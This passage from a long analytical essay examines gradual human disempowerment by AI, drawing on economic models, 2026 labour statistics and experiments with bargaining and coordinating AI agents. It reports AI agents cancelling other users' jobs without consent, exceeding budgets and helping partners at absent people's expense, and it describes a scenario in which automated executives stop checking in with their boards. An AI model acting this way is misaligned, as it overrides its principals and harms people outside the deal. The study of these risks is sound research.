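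Cooperation among agents plays a smaller part here than in the production web. Much of the damage would occur even if AI systems never traded with one another and just did their jobs well for firms and governments. Trade between automated firms adds to the damage by giving those firms customers and suppliers that aren't people. The production web is therefore closer to the supermarket example, in which people lose because others made a deal without them.

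*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the argument's assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough for their errors to be corrected. If that assumption is wrong, the rest of the argument needs re-examining. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions serve people to some degree, which is enough to show that there is something to lose. But if companies and states already ignore many people, part of the scenario has already happened without AI, and the remedies would have to do more than preserve what exists.

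### Would faithful agents let this happen?

Agents that serve their principals well ought to warn them about a disaster. In a discussion under Critch's post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked why the production web would harm the shareholders of its own companies. A company whose agents were faithful to its owners could automate, trade and produce as efficiently as any other, and spend the proceeds as the owners wished. Its automated chief executive could explain to the board where things were heading. Christiano concluded that the scenario was dangerous only to the extent that its AI systems were misaligned, that is, pursued something other than what their principals wanted.

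Critch replied by describing how such a board might behave. At first, the board meets its automated chief executive regularly to check that their aims still match. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board accepts this because its rivals are doing the same. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch mentioned antitrust law as one obstacle.

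Christiano was not persuaded. He argued that an agent would be a clear case of misalignment if it did good things only when someone could check, knowing that its other actions would lead to its principal's death.

Christiano and Critch disagree partly over what "aligned" means. Christiano usually treated an agent as either aligned or not, while Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned that small shortfalls compound. If 1 stands for perfect alignment, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This arithmetic fits the story only if errors multiply and nobody corrects them along the way. Regular board meetings would be one way to correct them, so the outcome depends a lot on how much those meetings cost.

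Christiano thought that looking after people would cost a company very little. Suppose the average investor saves 99% of their income and another saves 95%, spending the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second investor's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the second investor becomes 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, times richer, and their share falls by only about a third.

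Critch agreed that people would be cheap to support in the long run, but was more worried about the early years, when a slightly faster company or country might gain a lasting lead. Those with more humane aims would then copy its methods or invest in it, which would help it grow further. Christiano asked for a concrete example of how this would give anyone a decisive advantage and didn't find the answers convincing. The calculation favours Christiano if advantages stay as small as the gap in savings, but it hardly applies to a race in which being a few weeks faster wins the whole market.

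Others in the discussion wondered why faithful agents wouldn't arrange a truce themselves. Each automated chief executive could approach the others, and all their boards would welcome a deal. One commenter pointed out that a handful of governments could overrule the leading companies, and are few enough to bargain with one another. Their leaders would have a strong motive to agree if honest AI advisers told them that everyone, including them, was about to die. The dispute was over whether people would make a deal in time, since Critch had never denied that one would help.

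Honest advice also helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares people to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely speak up for them. These representatives can see other humans pursuing growth at the monkeys' expense, but seeing it doesn't give them the power to stop it. Monkeys without a representative are in an even weaker position, as are people without an agent.

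### Owners, voters and everyone else

Christiano's objection concerns shareholders, but even they may have conflicting interests. Another commenter noted that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where one of its shareholders lives. That shareholder is a principal as an investor but not as a resident. An agent that considered only the share price would serve the shareholder's financial interest at the expense of their health, though a more faithful agent would consider both.

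People who own nothing get no such help from a company's agents. In an interview, Wiblin put a broader objection based on the same thought to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. The objection is that if people own all the AI systems, they receive all the income from those systems and should end up richer and more powerful than before. Duvenaud agreed that trying to set up protections of this kind was a great idea.

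Davidson (2025) develops the objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that even after wages disappear, somebody will own the factories and computers, and faithful AI systems can invest on the owners' behalf. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it. Davidson expects this to leave wealth and power with a few people, such as investors, executives and senior officials. That would be very bad for everyone else, but it isn't the loss of control by all humans that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Davidson guesses that such a total loss, with AI systems that do what people want, is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

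Kulveit replied under the post that owning something on paper may not give a person much control over it. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he has very little of the say that monarchs had centuries ago in what it collects and how the money is spent. Property also depends on a state that enforces it. In another reply, written on Kulveit's behalf, the argument was that a worker who loses their savings can go back to work, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

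Another commenter pointed out that the example of the king has a weakness, because English kings did not lose their power quietly and gradually. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave up power after seeing what had happened to others. If AI systems took power from people in that way, it would look more like the violent takeover that Kulveit and colleagues contrast with their own scenario.

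Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about who controls a state. Davidson asks why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power when they could ask an honest AI system for advice. Kulveit thinks that leaders often serve the institutions they appear to run. If government AI systems were faithful to the state as a whole, officials could be left approving decisions they no longer influenced. If the systems were faithful to one leader, they would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship. Davidson replies that people would foresee officials losing influence and change the systems' goals, and that an AI system faithful to the state should pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

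The safeguards in these objections protect different people. Faithful company agents protect shareholders, and income from AI protects the people who own the AI. Taxes can protect people without shares if they can vote and the government still has to respect the result. Someone who owns no shares and lives in a poor country with no AI companies to tax gets nothing from these safeguards unless richer countries choose to share their income. For that person, it makes little difference whether AI systems or a few wealthy people end up in control.

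The two sides may each be right about part of the outcome. Davidson gives good reasons to doubt that faithful agents would let every human lose power, but those reasons don't show that most people would keep theirs. If most people lost power while others kept it, that would still be a very large exclusion harm.

### Can drift alone cause a permanent loss?

If most people started to lose influence, they might notice and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave this possibility out. The critique covers Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI add up until society collapses. Jedlička's main objection is that in both scenarios each loss makes the next more likely, and any resistance is too weak to matter.

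Jedlička lists several possible sources of resistance. People act on what they expect a technology to do to them, often before it happens, and they can organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise. The European Union also protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, so AI is unlikely to spread everywhere at the same speed or with the same effects.

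Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which people react to the expected arrival of very advanced AI strongly enough to change how AI develops. This could happen before the technology arrives. If many people believed a prediction that AI would disempower them, their reaction might then prevent that outcome.

The critique is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest, voting and regulation and give reasons why each might weaken. Surveillance could let a government stop unrest before it grew, and a country that held back from AI might fall behind one that didn't. But Kulveit and colleagues spend few pages on open conflict, and Jedlička is right that an angry public could change the course of events more than once.

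The past protests show that people are unlikely to accept a large loss quietly, but not that they would win. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Jedlička also doesn't rule out disempowerment, and accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them.

The scenarios rely on more than drift to make recovery impossible. Kasirzadeh's includes a triggering event that turns accumulated damage into collapse. In the production web, the factories have become "well-defended", meaning that somebody or something can keep the authorities out by force. The scenario from Kulveit and colleagues includes automated police and armies. Trade and replacement can explain how people end up with a small share of income and influence, but they don't by themselves explain why a government that still commanded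 an army couldn't take some of it back.

Dependence on AI is a partial explanation that requires no sudden event. If automated companies supplied nearly all food and power, shutting them down could kill the people it was meant to save. People's skills can also fade. In a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, as summarised in *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, people hand decisions to AI because they are slower than AI at making them, then lose the ability to make them, and finally find it increasingly hard to resist. Dependence and the loss of skills can both build up over years. They would make recovery slow and expensive, though people could still attempt it in stages as long as they controlled the law and the security forces.

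Davidson thinks a slow decline would give people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI, so most of the work on it can wait. This argument is more convincing for absolute disempowerment, in which people would easily notice hunger, than for relative disempowerment, in which their incomes may rise while their influence falls. People who feel richer every year may see little reason to risk a conflict with the companies they depend on.

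## Can voluntary trade leave people unable to support themselves?

Both sides of a voluntary trade expect to gain from it, and a person can gain by trading even with someone who is better at everything. This gives economists a standard reason to doubt that people could become destitute in a rich economy. But these facts don't guarantee that people could always earn a living by trading with AI systems, however capable the systems became.

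### What comparative advantage guarantees

Suppose that in an hour a clerk can translate one page or check four invoices, while an AI system can translate 20 pages or check 40 invoices. The AI is 20 times as fast at translating but only 10 times as fast at checking invoices. To check one invoice, the clerk gives up a quarter of a page of translation, while the AI gives up half a page. Because the clerk gives up less, economists say the clerk has a comparative advantage in checking invoices.

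Suppose also that the AI costs $5 an hour to run and that companies can run as many copies as they like. Competition will push the price of a translated page down to $0.25 and the price of a checked invoice down to $0.125. In an hour, a clerk who needs something translated can either translate one page or check four invoices, earn $0.50 and buy two pages, so trade doubles what the clerk gets for an hour's work.

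But the clerk's wage can't rise above $0.50, because nobody will pay more for an hour of human work than it costs to have an AI do the same work. If the clerk's food, housing and other necessities cost $2 for each hour worked, the wage covers only a quarter of them.

Comparative advantage guarantees that the clerk does better by trading than by not trading, but the wage may still be too low to live on, or lower than last year's. The clerk may have earned $20 an hour before the AI arrived.

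The clerk's maximum wage would be higher if chips were scarce. Checking four invoices takes the AI a tenth of an hour. If the same chips could earn $40 an hour designing medicines, using them for the invoices would cost their owner $4 in lost income, so the clerk could charge up to $4 for checking them. This would help the clerk only as long as companies couldn't build enough chips for all the more valuable work.

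AI might also make necessities cheaper. The clerk could live on $0.50 an hour if necessities cost $0.40 per hour worked, so a low wage is a problem only if the cost of living doesn't fall with it.

### Owning assets, and competing for land

Suppose a second clerk has the same skills and does the same work but also owns assets that pay $3 an hour. Unlike the first clerk, this one can afford necessities. The second clerk's income is $3.50 an hour, which leaves $1.50 after necessities, and would still leave $1 if the work disappeared.

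Competition for land and energy could put even the second clerk in difficulty. Suppose $1.20 of the $2 goes on things that need a lot of land or energy, such as food, housing and heating, and $0.80 goes on everything else. AI might cut the $0.80 to $0.20. But if a farmer pays $1,000 a year to rent a field, a company might pay $3,000 to cover it with solar panels that power AI systems. Farmers then have to match that rent, and food prices rise.

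If the $1.20 triples to $3.60, an hour's necessities cost $3.80. The second clerk is then $0.30 short, and the first clerk's shortfall grows from $1.50 to $3.30, even though nobody has cheated or threatened either of them.

Korinek and Stiglitz described a similar sequence in their 2017 paper, an early treatment of the problem. They imagined AI systems that act for themselves and have no human owners. At first, these systems compete mainly for things like silicon, which people hardly need, so people benefit from cheap goods. As the systems multiply, they bid up the prices of land and energy until ordinary people can't afford enough of either. Korinek and Stiglitz think the population might then shrink without anyone starving, because more and more people would decide they couldn't afford children.

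They also mention that this might take a long time, because people use only about 0.1% of the energy that the Earth receives from the sun, so the energy supply could grow a great deal before it ran short.

### An efficient economy in which people starve

Economists can call an outcome like this efficient. According to the first welfare theorem, a market outcome is on the Pareto frontier if markets are competitive, there are no externalities, and everyone would always like a little more of something.

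To prove this, suppose some other outcome would leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Anyone better off must be getting goods that cost more than their income, because otherwise they would have bought those goods already. Everyone else must be getting goods that cost at least as much as their income, because with money left over they could have bought something they liked better. So all these goods cost more than everyone's combined income. But that income equals the value, at the same prices, of everything the economy can supply, so the economy can't supply them.

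The proof works for incomes of any size, including zero. Textbooks usually avoid the question of survival by assuming that everyone could stay alive without trading. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, dropped this assumption because few people are self-sufficient. In a Walrasian equilibrium, prices balance supply and demand in every market of a competitive economy. (Peter Hammond is not the Hammond of the three-way classification.)

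The paper's main example is a farming economy, illustrated here with numbers. Suppose 100 people live on 200 acres. One acre and one month of work produce one ration, which keeps a person alive for a year. Each person can work four months a year. The land can produce 200 rations a year, twice as many as the people need, but 40 people own five acres each and the other 60 own no land.

Farming all the land takes 200 months of work, but 100 people offer 400 months. As long as they all compete for work, wages fall towards zero and the landless can't buy food. The supply of labor matches demand only when 50 workers are left. Fifty landless people starve, the other ten earn exactly one ration each, and each landowner eats 4.75 rations.

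The survivors eat all 200 rations, so saving anyone else would mean taking food from one of them. The outcome is therefore Pareto efficient. Coles and Hammond conclude that starvation of this kind is not a market failure, and that Pareto efficiency is an inadequate ethical standard without a judgement about poverty or the distribution of income.

The landless can't support themselves by forming an economy of their own, because without land they would grow nothing. In cooperative game theory terms, their coalition can obtain nothing by itself, so it has nothing to bargain with. People who lost their jobs to AI and tried to go on working for one another would face the same difficulty, because they would need to own or be able to afford land, energy and tools.

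Coles and Hammond also compare remedies. If everyone had two acres, each person could grow two rations. A 50% tax on land rents, paid out equally, would give each person one ration and still leave each landowner with 3.5. A tax-funded food subsidy would save nobody, because producers' prices would rise until shoppers paid the same as before. This last result depends on every ration needing the same fixed amounts of land and work.

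In the farming economy, the wage recovers to one ration once enough workers have died. AI would prevent this recovery in the clerks' economy. Companies can always run more copies of the AI, so the wage stays at $0.50 however few people are looking for work.

### Famine as a loss of entitlements

Coles and Hammond built on the work of the economist Amartya Sen, who studied famines by looking at what people could get in exchange for what they had, which he called their exchange entitlements. A farm labourer may have only work to exchange. If wages fall or food prices rise, that work buys less food, and the labourer can starve even when the shops are full.

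Sen's best-known case was the Bengal famine of 1943, in which the price of rice rose far faster than the wages of many rural workers. Other scholars have disputed how much rice there was. Coles and Hammond mention an older example from France. Turgot, the government's representative in the Limousin region, thought the famine of 1770 owed much to people's lack of money to buy grain.

The first clerk suffers the same kind of loss. The economy produces more than before and the clerk's skills are as good as ever, but an hour's work buys less food.

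### What wages depend on in economic models

In one of their 2017 models, Korinek and Stiglitz treat machines as perfect substitutes for human workers. Adding a machine then shifts income from workers to the owners of whatever the machines and workers both use, such as buildings and land. In the long run, companies can put up more buildings, so the gains go to the owners of things in fixed supply, such as land.

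A simple formula shows how large the shift can be. Let output be Y = √(T × L), where T is the amount of land and L is all the work done by people and machines. Half of the output goes to landowners and half pays for work. Suppose people do all the work at first and output is 100, so landowners and workers each get 50. If machines then increase L a hundredfold, output rises tenfold to 1,000 and landowners get 500. The other 500 pays for work, but people now do only a hundredth of it, so their wages fall by nine-tenths, from 50 to 5.

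Machines may be less perfect substitutes than this. In *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025), the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily AI can replace human labour. If σ is below 1, the two work best together, and more AI makes people more productive. If σ is above 1, human wages fall relative to what AI labour earns.

Wages can rise even as the human share of output shrinks, though. Suppose production needs only human labour H and AI labour A, with Y = (½√H + ½√A)², so σ = 2. If each starts at one unit, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises output about thirtyfold. The human share of output drops from 50% to 9%, but wages rise to 5.5 times their original level. In models like these, wages fall when AI is a close substitute for people and both need something in limited supply, like the land in the earlier formula.

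*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) models how much work is left for people as AI becomes more capable and replacing workers becomes cheaper. Human work shrinks if AI adoption outpaces growth in the total amount of work. Suppose AI does 20 of 100 units of work, leaving 80 for people. A year later, AI does 30% of the work. If the total has grown to 110 units, people have 77, but if it has grown to 120, they have 84. The model belongs to the Marxian tradition, in which profit comes only from human labour. Few economists accept that view, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it.

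### What might keep people's incomes up

People may still want humans for some work, such as nursing, teaching or live music. If patients insist on a human nurse, the low cost of AI doesn't limit the nurse's wage, but the patients have to be able to pay it. Suppose the owners of land and AI companies together receive $1,000 an hour and spend a fifth of it on such work. That $200 would pay 100 people $2 an hour each, but 400 people only $0.50. These workers could also buy services from one another, but they would still need money from the owners to pay for land and energy.

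A government could pay for people's work instead. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, as Irwin and Brown report in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). He prefers this to relying on cash payments, partly because workers can demand better pay and conditions when jobs are plentiful. Korinek and Stiglitz say that subsidising jobs is better than handing out money if people also find meaning in their work.

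Other workers might have skills that AI companies need. Korinek and Stiglitz expected skilled programmers to gain a great deal at first, but that looks less likely now that AI systems write so much code. A scarce skill protects only the people who have it, and that protection ends once AI systems acquire the skill too.

Income from ownership doesn't depend on the owner's skill, as the second clerk's income shows. But people have to own enough to begin with, and keep it. Korinek and Stiglitz think many would be tempted to sell, because AI systems might be more patient than people and earn more from the same land, so they could offer a high price. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest limiting people's ability to sell such assets to AI systems, and giving everyone a permanent right to use some energy. Alternatively, people could receive an income that rises with the prices of land and energy.

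Whether people can support themselves also depends on what they own. The second clerk's $3 an hour is no longer enough when rents triple, but someone who owns a house, a field and some solar panels can keep using them however much their prices rise. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that all of this assumes the AI systems respect property rights.

People who own nothing would need help funded by taxes. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that a government could tax landowners' gains without discouraging production, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. In the example where output rises to 1,000, a 10% tax on rents would raise 50. Human workers would then have 55 instead of the 50 they started with, and landowners would have 450, which is also more than they had before the machines arrived.

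This requires a government that can collect the tax and wants to share it with the people who lost their wages, including any who live in other countries. Korinek and Stiglitz also warn that redistribution can cost too much to compensate everyone, in which case the losers have good reason to oppose the technology. Private charity might help some of the people left without support, but Coles and Hammond point out that each donor would rather leave the giving to others.

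### What the figures show so far

American workers are receiving a smaller share of what businesses produce. Pay and benefits made up 53.0% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The sector accounts for about three-quarters of the economy, so the figure isn't comparable with the share of about 60% that Kulveit and colleagues gave for all national income. The Bureau had earlier published 52.8% for the second quarter, but it has since revised the data back to 2021, so the two figures don't show a recovery.

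After inflation, workers' average hourly pay and benefits still rose by 1.0% over the year, though output per hour rose faster, by 2.1%. But this average includes only people who have work, so it leaves out anyone who has lost a job or never found one.

The labour share began to fall long before today's AI. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the decline to weaker unions and factory jobs moving abroad, and more recently to automation and "potentially" AI.

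Only part of the income that workers don't receive goes to owners. In Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026), the economist Ray Perryman notes that about 17 cents of each dollar of gross income covers the wear and ageing of equipment, and about 10 cents goes in taxes. Even after allowing for both, owners' profits, interest and rents have grown from about 17% of net income in 2000 to 22.6% now. Some of this income reaches workers through their retirement accounts.

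The evidence on jobs is also mixed. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study work, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to Irwin and Brown's summary of the report, the United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

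In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level work was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021–2026. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. We would expect this pattern if AI is taking over the routine tasks on which young workers used to learn. But the researchers name AI only as a possible cause of the missing jobs. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued.

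Other figures look less alarming. Employers had 7.5 million unfilled jobs in September 2026, and layoffs held nearly steady at 1.6 million, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Unemployment was 4.2%. But UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026), citing *Fortune*, reports that job growth fell from 2 million in 2024 to 584,000 in 2025. One researcher quoted there blames tougher immigration policy for slower workforce growth, which would reduce hiring even if AI had no effect.

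Some forecasters even expect a shortage of workers. KESQ's *As college graduates fret over finding jobs, a record shortage of workers* (2026) cites a projection that more than 18 million college-educated Americans will leave the workforce between 2024 and 2032, while fewer than 14 million join it. The expected shortages include those of nurses, teachers and construction workers, and are mostly in jobs that AI generally can't do now. If AI or robots learned to do those jobs sooner than expected, the shortage would be smaller.

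A shortage of workers in one occupation may not help someone who loses a job in another. The McKinsey report *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. Yet about 11 million workers might have to change occupation, and only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Most of the shrinking jobs pay badly, while most of the growing ones pay well and about 85% of them require a credential or certificate. A clerk who loses her job might therefore be unable to earn a living even in a country that is short of nurses.

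These statistics don't measure how much AI agents trade with one another. By late April, agents had paid roughly $50 million over x402, about a thousandth of 1% of the $4.7 trillion that Perryman gives for annual American corporate profits. x402 is only one payment system, but trade on that scale is far too small to have changed the national labour share. If AI is already holding back pay or hiring, the cause is more likely the work it does inside companies.

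## What do experiments show about cooperating agents and the people left out?

Because trade among AI agents is still so small, most of the evidence on how it affects people comes from experiments. Researchers have found that agents tend to favour what other AI systems have written, stronger agents get better terms than weaker ones, agents that help each other can harm someone who is absent, and agents often fail to work together. Harm to an absent party is closest to the supermarket example, but it has the least evidence.

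### A taste for AI-written text

A person can be left out of a sale because the buyer's agent chose someone else. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, tested whether language models make that choice fairly. They asked models to choose between goods, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The method resembles studies of job discrimination in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's apparent race. For both consumer products and academic papers, the models mostly favoured the text that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written. A 2025 version added films and several newer models, and the same tendency appeared.

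The models may have preferred the AI-written text because it was better. To check, the researchers also asked people to choose, and people preferred the AI's text less strongly than the models did. This suggests the models were responding to something other than quality, but that conclusion depends on whether the human judges' preferences reflect what buyers want. After a published critique, the researchers defended their choice of texts and their use of human judges.

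The models' choices don't seem to reflect strong loyalty to their own kind. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) compared the results by which model wrote each text and which model chose, and found no detectable sign that models preferred their own writing to other models' writing. A general preference for the way language models write would explain this better than favouritism.

Agents' preference for AI output could still cost people money. Suppose two potters sell equally good bowls, and one has a chatbot write the description. If 60 of 100 buyers' agents choose the bowl with the AI-written description, the other potter makes 40 sales instead of 50. Nobody intended to exclude this potter, who could recover the lost sales by using the same chatbot, so the loss would last only for sellers who can't or won't use one. The experiment shows agents favouring AI output, not cooperating,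 because the models only made choices and never dealt with each other.

Knowing why agents behave this way helps predict what they will do elsewhere. Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that an agent might help a copy of itself because it cares about the group or because they share a goal. An agent that cares about the group should keep helping when its interests diverge from the copy's, while one that helped only because of a shared goal should stop.

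To tell such motives apart, Perrault and Wilder built a simulation in which each model pays 10 credits a round for its upkeep and the platform shuts it down if its balance falls below zero. The model chooses a package of work that pays both itself and another model. In one round, the choosing model has 9 credits and the other has 20, so the chooser must earn at least 1 credit to survive, while the other is safe for now. Perrault and Wilder found that different models had substantially different reasons for their behaviour. They also warn that small changes in how a task is described can change a model's behaviour dramatically, which limits how far researchers can use any experiment in this field to predict what agents will do in a real market.

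### When one side has the better agent

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for up to 30 rounds of offers.

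OpenAI's o3 was the strongest bargainer as both buyer and seller, and GPT-3.5 was the weakest. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, and DeepSeek-R1 made 12 times as much. GPT-4o-mini bargained hard and made the most on each sale, but it closed so few sales that its total profit suffered. Zhu and colleagues also tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and found that larger models generally got better prices in both roles.

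When the other side used GPT-3.5, sellers had more to gain from a better agent than buyers did. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, while changing the buyer's model moved it by at most 2.6 points.

Some agents also failed the people they represented in ways that had little to do with the other side's skill. Buyers' agents sometimes spent more than their budget or paid more than the retail price, and sellers' agents sometimes sold below cost. Buyers' agents with generous budgets tended to settle early, even though they had been told to get the lowest price they could.

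Those models are now old, and nobody really owned or wanted the goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the classified-ads marketplace for 69 employees, used newer models and real belongings. It also had a second purpose that the participants didn't know about. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People exchanged goods based on one of the all-Opus markets, and the other three were only for research.

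Agents running Opus, the better model, got better terms than agents running Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were sizeable, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

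People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got for them and 11 preferred what Haiku got, a split that could easily be due to chance. They answered after seeing their results from all four markets side by side. An ordinary customer would see only one result and have even less chance of spotting a bad agent.

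The prices are limited evidence, partly because the volunteers all worked for an AI company and were trading with colleagues. Anthropic also notes that Opus may have found better opportunities, in which case the estimates overstate its skill at bargaining.

In both *Project Deal* and Zhu and colleagues' experiment, stronger agents out-bargained weaker ones. But the people who did worse still had agents of their own, and many of them probably gained from trading. One seller represented by Haiku, for example, received $38 for a broken bicycle. Neither experiment measured what happened to people without an agent.

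Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for five minutes about their tastes. Their agents then traded the books. Each person and their agent also ranked the same ten books separately. The agent put a pair of books in the same order as the person 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

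The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. When Anthropic re-ran the trades dozens of times with different models and instructions, the model again affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. An agent that knows too little about the person it represents will know even less about outsiders, whom it never talks to, so it could harm them without intending to.

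### Agents that fail to work together

Other experiments found that agents cooperate badly, which is a different problem from cooperating well at someone else's expense. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that an agent works efficiently with another agent it can treat as a tool, giving it a task and getting a result back. It does worse when the other agent is more like a colleague, with its own goals and no clear rank.

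*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared using one agent to serve everybody who shares something scarce with giving each person a separate agent. The experiments covered 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five recent models.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers had computing jobs of differing importance to run overnight, and their shared budget was too small to run them all. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent completed work worth 64% of the best possible total. Separate agents reached 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't.

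Larger teams did worse partly because many agents did nothing. With GPT-5.6-sol, 82% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 25% did in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had a higher total score than other runs of the same scenario, so the group did better while some users lost out.

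A second setting was a fully booked clinic, where an urgent patient could get an appointment only if someone else's routine appointment was moved. Paliskara and colleagues counted a case as a success only if the urgent patient was booked in time and the displaced patient got a new appointment. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, separate Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70% of cases and a single agent in 85%. In more than half of the cases where the separate agents missed the deadline, they had booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The patient the agent was acting for therefore waited longer so that another patient could keep a routine appointment.

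These are failures of coordination because the agents missed a better result that was available to the group. In a third setting, programmers' agents had to get corrections into shared software before a deadline. They achieved about 80% of the best possible value, compared with 92% or 93% for a single agent. Once they had a lead agent and knew the order of priority and which correction to drop, they reached 97%. The users as a group gained from better coordination. In the supermarket example, it would only help the farms and the chain carry out the same contracts more smoothly, and the families would still pay more for food.

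### Fifty copies and two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied a simpler kind of failure. Fifty agents, each a separate copy of the same small GPT model, chose every day between two identical roads. If n of the 50 took a road, the journey took

20 + 80 × n/50 minutes

so an even split gave everyone a journey of 60 minutes. Each morning, the agents received a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before. Their journeys then averaged 64 minutes, close to the best possible. But when the researchers added one sentence warning that many other drivers might follow the tip, the average rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents ended up on the same road.

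Each agent apparently expected the others to switch, so it stayed where it was. Nearly all of them did this because they were copies of one model and had all read the same sentence. The agents never spread out, even though the researchers continued these runs for 100 days.

Suppose 47 agents are on one road and 3 are on the other. The journey on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. If one agent switched to the quiet road, its journey would take 26.4 minutes, a saving of almost 69. The other 46 on the crowded road would each save 1.6 minutes, and the three already on the quiet road would each take 1.6 minutes longer. In total, the switch would save the group about 138 minutes.

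Game theorists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. The crowded road was not one, since almost any agent could have saved its user more than an hour by choosing differently. The result therefore counts as a failure to coordinate. The agents did badly at their own objective of a short journey, whereas the agents in the freight example fully achieved theirs.

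Ezaki and colleagues found that models from two other companies also avoided the recommended road more when warned, but didn't get stuck on one road. The GPT model didn't get stuck either when it had time to reason before answering. Journeys were shorter when only about a quarter of the agents got the warning and the rest saw the previous day's travel times than when every agent saw the travel times alone.

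People reacted differently, and in twelve all-human groups traffic stayed close to an even split with or without the warning. The researchers then mixed people and agents in groups of 20. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's only 44, because people took the road that the agents avoided. The group's overall average of 71 minutes does not show this 36-minute gap. The people without an agent did better than those an agent would have been driving for, so having no agent is not always a disadvantage, at least when the agents perform badly and people are free to take advantage of it.

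### Helping a partner at someone else's expense

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that unprompted help between AI agents often harmed a team outside the exchange. People also help their partners at others' expense, and two experiments suggest when this is likely.

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, had pairs of people roll dice in private. The first player rolled a die and reported the number. The second player saw the report, then rolled another die and reported a number. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number of euros, so a pair of sixes paid €6 each. If the reports differed, both earned nothing.

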